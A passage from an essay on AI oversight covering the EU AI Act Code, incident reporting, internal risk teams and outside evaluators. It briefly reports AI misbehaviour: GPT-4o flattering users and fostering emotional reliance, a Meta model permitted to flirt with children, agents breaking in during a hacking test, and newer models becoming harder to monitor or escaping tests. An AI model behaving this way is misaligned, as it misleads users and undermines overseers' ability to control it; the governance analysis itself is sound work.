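Flattery comes close to the Code's definition of harmful manipulation, which is the "strategic distortion" of people's behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The Code emphasizes influence that builds over several exchanges and that people can't easily detect. GPT-4o flattered a very large population in this way. But it had learned to please whoever was typing, and nobody had aimed it at a particular belief, so "strategic" and "targeting" fit badly. A regulator could reply that the Code lists misalignment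 with human intent as a source of systemic risk and is meant to be interpreted in line with its purpose.

Emotional reliance does not clearly meet the condition about advanced capabilities, because people can evidently come to depend on a model that is no longer at the frontier. Some users were so attached to GPT-4o that they protested when OpenAI retired it, though newer and more capable models were available.

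Meta's content standards are even harder to fit into the Code, because even an old, small model can flirt with a child if its training rewards that. The fault lay in a document that told staff which answers to accept. The Code treats harm to children as something to consider, but a company could thoroughly assess its model's advanced capabilities without anyone rereading that document.

The duty to report serious incidents covers more of these cases, though only after someone has been hurt. A company that learns its model led to a death, or finds this reasonably likely, must tell the AI Office within 10 days. It has 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. It must later analyze the cause, including which of the model's outputs contributed. Someone would then have to examine the chatbot's replies as well as the user's conduct. OpenAI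 is not known to have examined the replies when it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But a company that denies its model contributed to a death, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, may conclude that it has nothing to report.

Other EU rules cover part of what the Code misses. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban applies to tools like Grok's, however advanced the model is.

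### Who signed, and what the EU has enforced

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it accepted the rules on responsibility but not those on transparency and copyright. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI.

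The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. This power to stop a product belongs to a regulator, not to anyone inside the company.

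When enforcement began, the AI Office was adding 38 people and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, published by KIRO 7. The experts behind the safety chapter had asked for such a channel, and for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

In late August, the office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set covered security, outside testing, and how companies monitor models after release. On November 6, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from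 the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

The questions also cover reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Korbak believes he lost his job at OpenAI over the same concern.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" both companies in October, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. Euronews also asked whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Under the Code, companies should manage risks during development too. But the strongest penalty, losing access to the market, would have little effect on a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

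Campaigners, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote an open letter, summarized by Uuk, about a more basic weakness, which is that the most demanding duties rely on what companies say about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

### The three lines of defense

The Code's division of roles closely resembles the "three lines of defense", a model that companies have long used to manage risk. The people who run an activity own its risks. A separate group sets limits, gives advice and challenges the owners' decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors set out the model in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

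Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied this model to AI developers. Suppose a company wants to prevent its model from flattering users. The post-training team would own the risk and have to keep flattery below an agreed limit. A risk group outside post-training would set that limit, run its own tests and object if the model failed. The auditors would check that the risk group had run its tests, that somebody had answered its objections, and that nobody had quietly raised the limit before launch. They would not need to judge whether an answer was too flattering.

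The teams at AI developers do not fit these positions neatly. Model-behavior staff are owners, since they train how the assistant speaks. Alignment researchers are owners when they develop training methods and challengers when they test someone else's model. Anthropic's alignment team does both for Claude's character, so under this framework another group needs to check that part of its work.

Policy-enforcement staff also have both roles. They run classifiers and ban accounts, so they are responsible for whether those safeguards work. They also check the builders' work when they test a new model against the usage policy. A company could easily count such a team as an independent check even though nobody outside the team tests its classifiers. Responsible-AI reviewers and frontier-risk teams fit the checking role better, provided they can do more than advise.

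Internal audit seems to be the missing part, since auditors play no visible role in the public accounts of Gemini's pictures, the GPT-4o update or the Hugging Face attack. After the GPT-4o update, auditors could have asked who received the testers' doubts and why the release went ahead anyway, but the audit would still have needed people who understood post-training. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which concerns the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, Schuett expected few companies to have the expertise to set up AI risk management on their own.

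The model can also lead each group to rely too much on the other. Builders may take less care because they expect the risk group to catch mistakes, while the risk group may assume that the builders know their own product. Similarly, before the Hugging Face attack, testers had switched off the agents' safeguards and could rely on the environment to contain the agents.

### Independence and its costs

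The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. NASA's safety organization depended heavily on the shuttle program for its resources.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for an independent technical authority in its 2003 report. The authority would set technical requirements, and nobody else could grant exceptions to them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

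The power to decide what counts as an anomaly would have mattered at OpenAI when testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o and when on-call staff let the hacking test continue in June 2026. In both cases, someone had seen the warning but still had to judge whether it was a problem. A person who doesn't have to meet a launch date can more easily decide that a warning is a problem.

However, a separate team may know too little, have too little influence and be unable to fix problems itself. When Google's reviewers moved to global affairs, they feared losing touch with the Gemini developers. OpenAI's separate Superalignment team could not get the computing power it wanted. Anthropic's Safeguards team has to ask other teams to change Claude. Such problems are part of the case for Microsoft's embedded ethics staff and OpenAI's merged reporting line.

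The comparison with spaceflight has limits too. NASA's authority would have had engineering requirements to enforce, including the existing requirement that debris should not hit the shuttle. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited flattery in 2025, but the company had no release test for it. An independent authority at OpenAI would first have had to decide how much flattery was too much, and would probably have needed help from the people who trained the model.

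These objections are strong against a team that has only independence, but weaker against the authority the Board proposed for NASA, which would have had its own money and control over exceptions. The Code provides some of the same support, since its monitoring executive should have information and computing power as well as distance from the product. But it gives that executive no stated right to block a launch, which NASA's proposed authority would have had.

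### Audits, accords and embedded evaluators

People outside the company can be more independent still. At a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticized a system in which companies write their own tests and grade themselves. The table compares four newer arrangements.

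| Outside check | What it covers | Can the checker stop a release? | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations under the EU Code | Systemic risks of the most advanced models | No, but the Commission can restrict market access | Commission seeking information from companies |
| Audits under Illinois's SB 315 | Compliance with rules on catastrophic risk | No such power in published summaries | Signed in July; audit duty starts in 2028 |
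| White House accord | Capabilities, alignment and safety practices | No; the accord is voluntary | Six companies have signed |
| Embedded evaluators | Training, deployment and internal safety practices | Not under the announced terms | First evaluator named at Anthropic; OpenAI was finalizing contracts in October |

Under the Code, outside evaluators must test a model for systemic risk unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The evaluators should get enough time, for example at least 20 business days, and a version of the model with few safeguards. They must also not depend financially on the company, though the Code does not specify how large a fee would make them dependent.

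The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law requires yearly independent audits of developers that have revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risks that also covers internal governance and the use of models inside the company (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from asking companies to document their safety work to making them show that it works as intended.

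An auditor could therefore find that a company had promised an independent review and skipped it. But the company's framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, and a developer with no rule about flattery can't be found to have broken one. The penalties are also small. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company big enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

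The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is broader but weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (xAI's newer name) and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An assistant that flatters users could fall under those terms more easily than under SB 315. Meta accepted this text, although it had rejected the EU's Code. No regulator can fine Meta for breaking the promise.

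Embedded evaluators would see the most. Amodei proposed in September to give outsiders access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, these evaluators could watch training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and deploys its models. An embedded evaluator might have heard about OpenAI's message board before the attack, whereas METR arrived after it.

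Anthropic's first choice shows how hard it is to combine such access with independence. It named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay Faculty directly for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

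Control over the findings was still in dispute in October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms, which could include Faculty. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

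In an October post quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI promised to announce details of its contracts with assessors in the coming weeks. It is unclear whether any embedded evaluator had begun work at either company by December. Even an evaluator with full access and the right to publish could stop a model only by persuading managers.

In his November 30 essay, Amodei proposed changing that by law. Mathur reports that government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test frontier models, and regulators could block a release if they found the risk unacceptable. Regulators could also block training and internal use, so the law would cover research models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.
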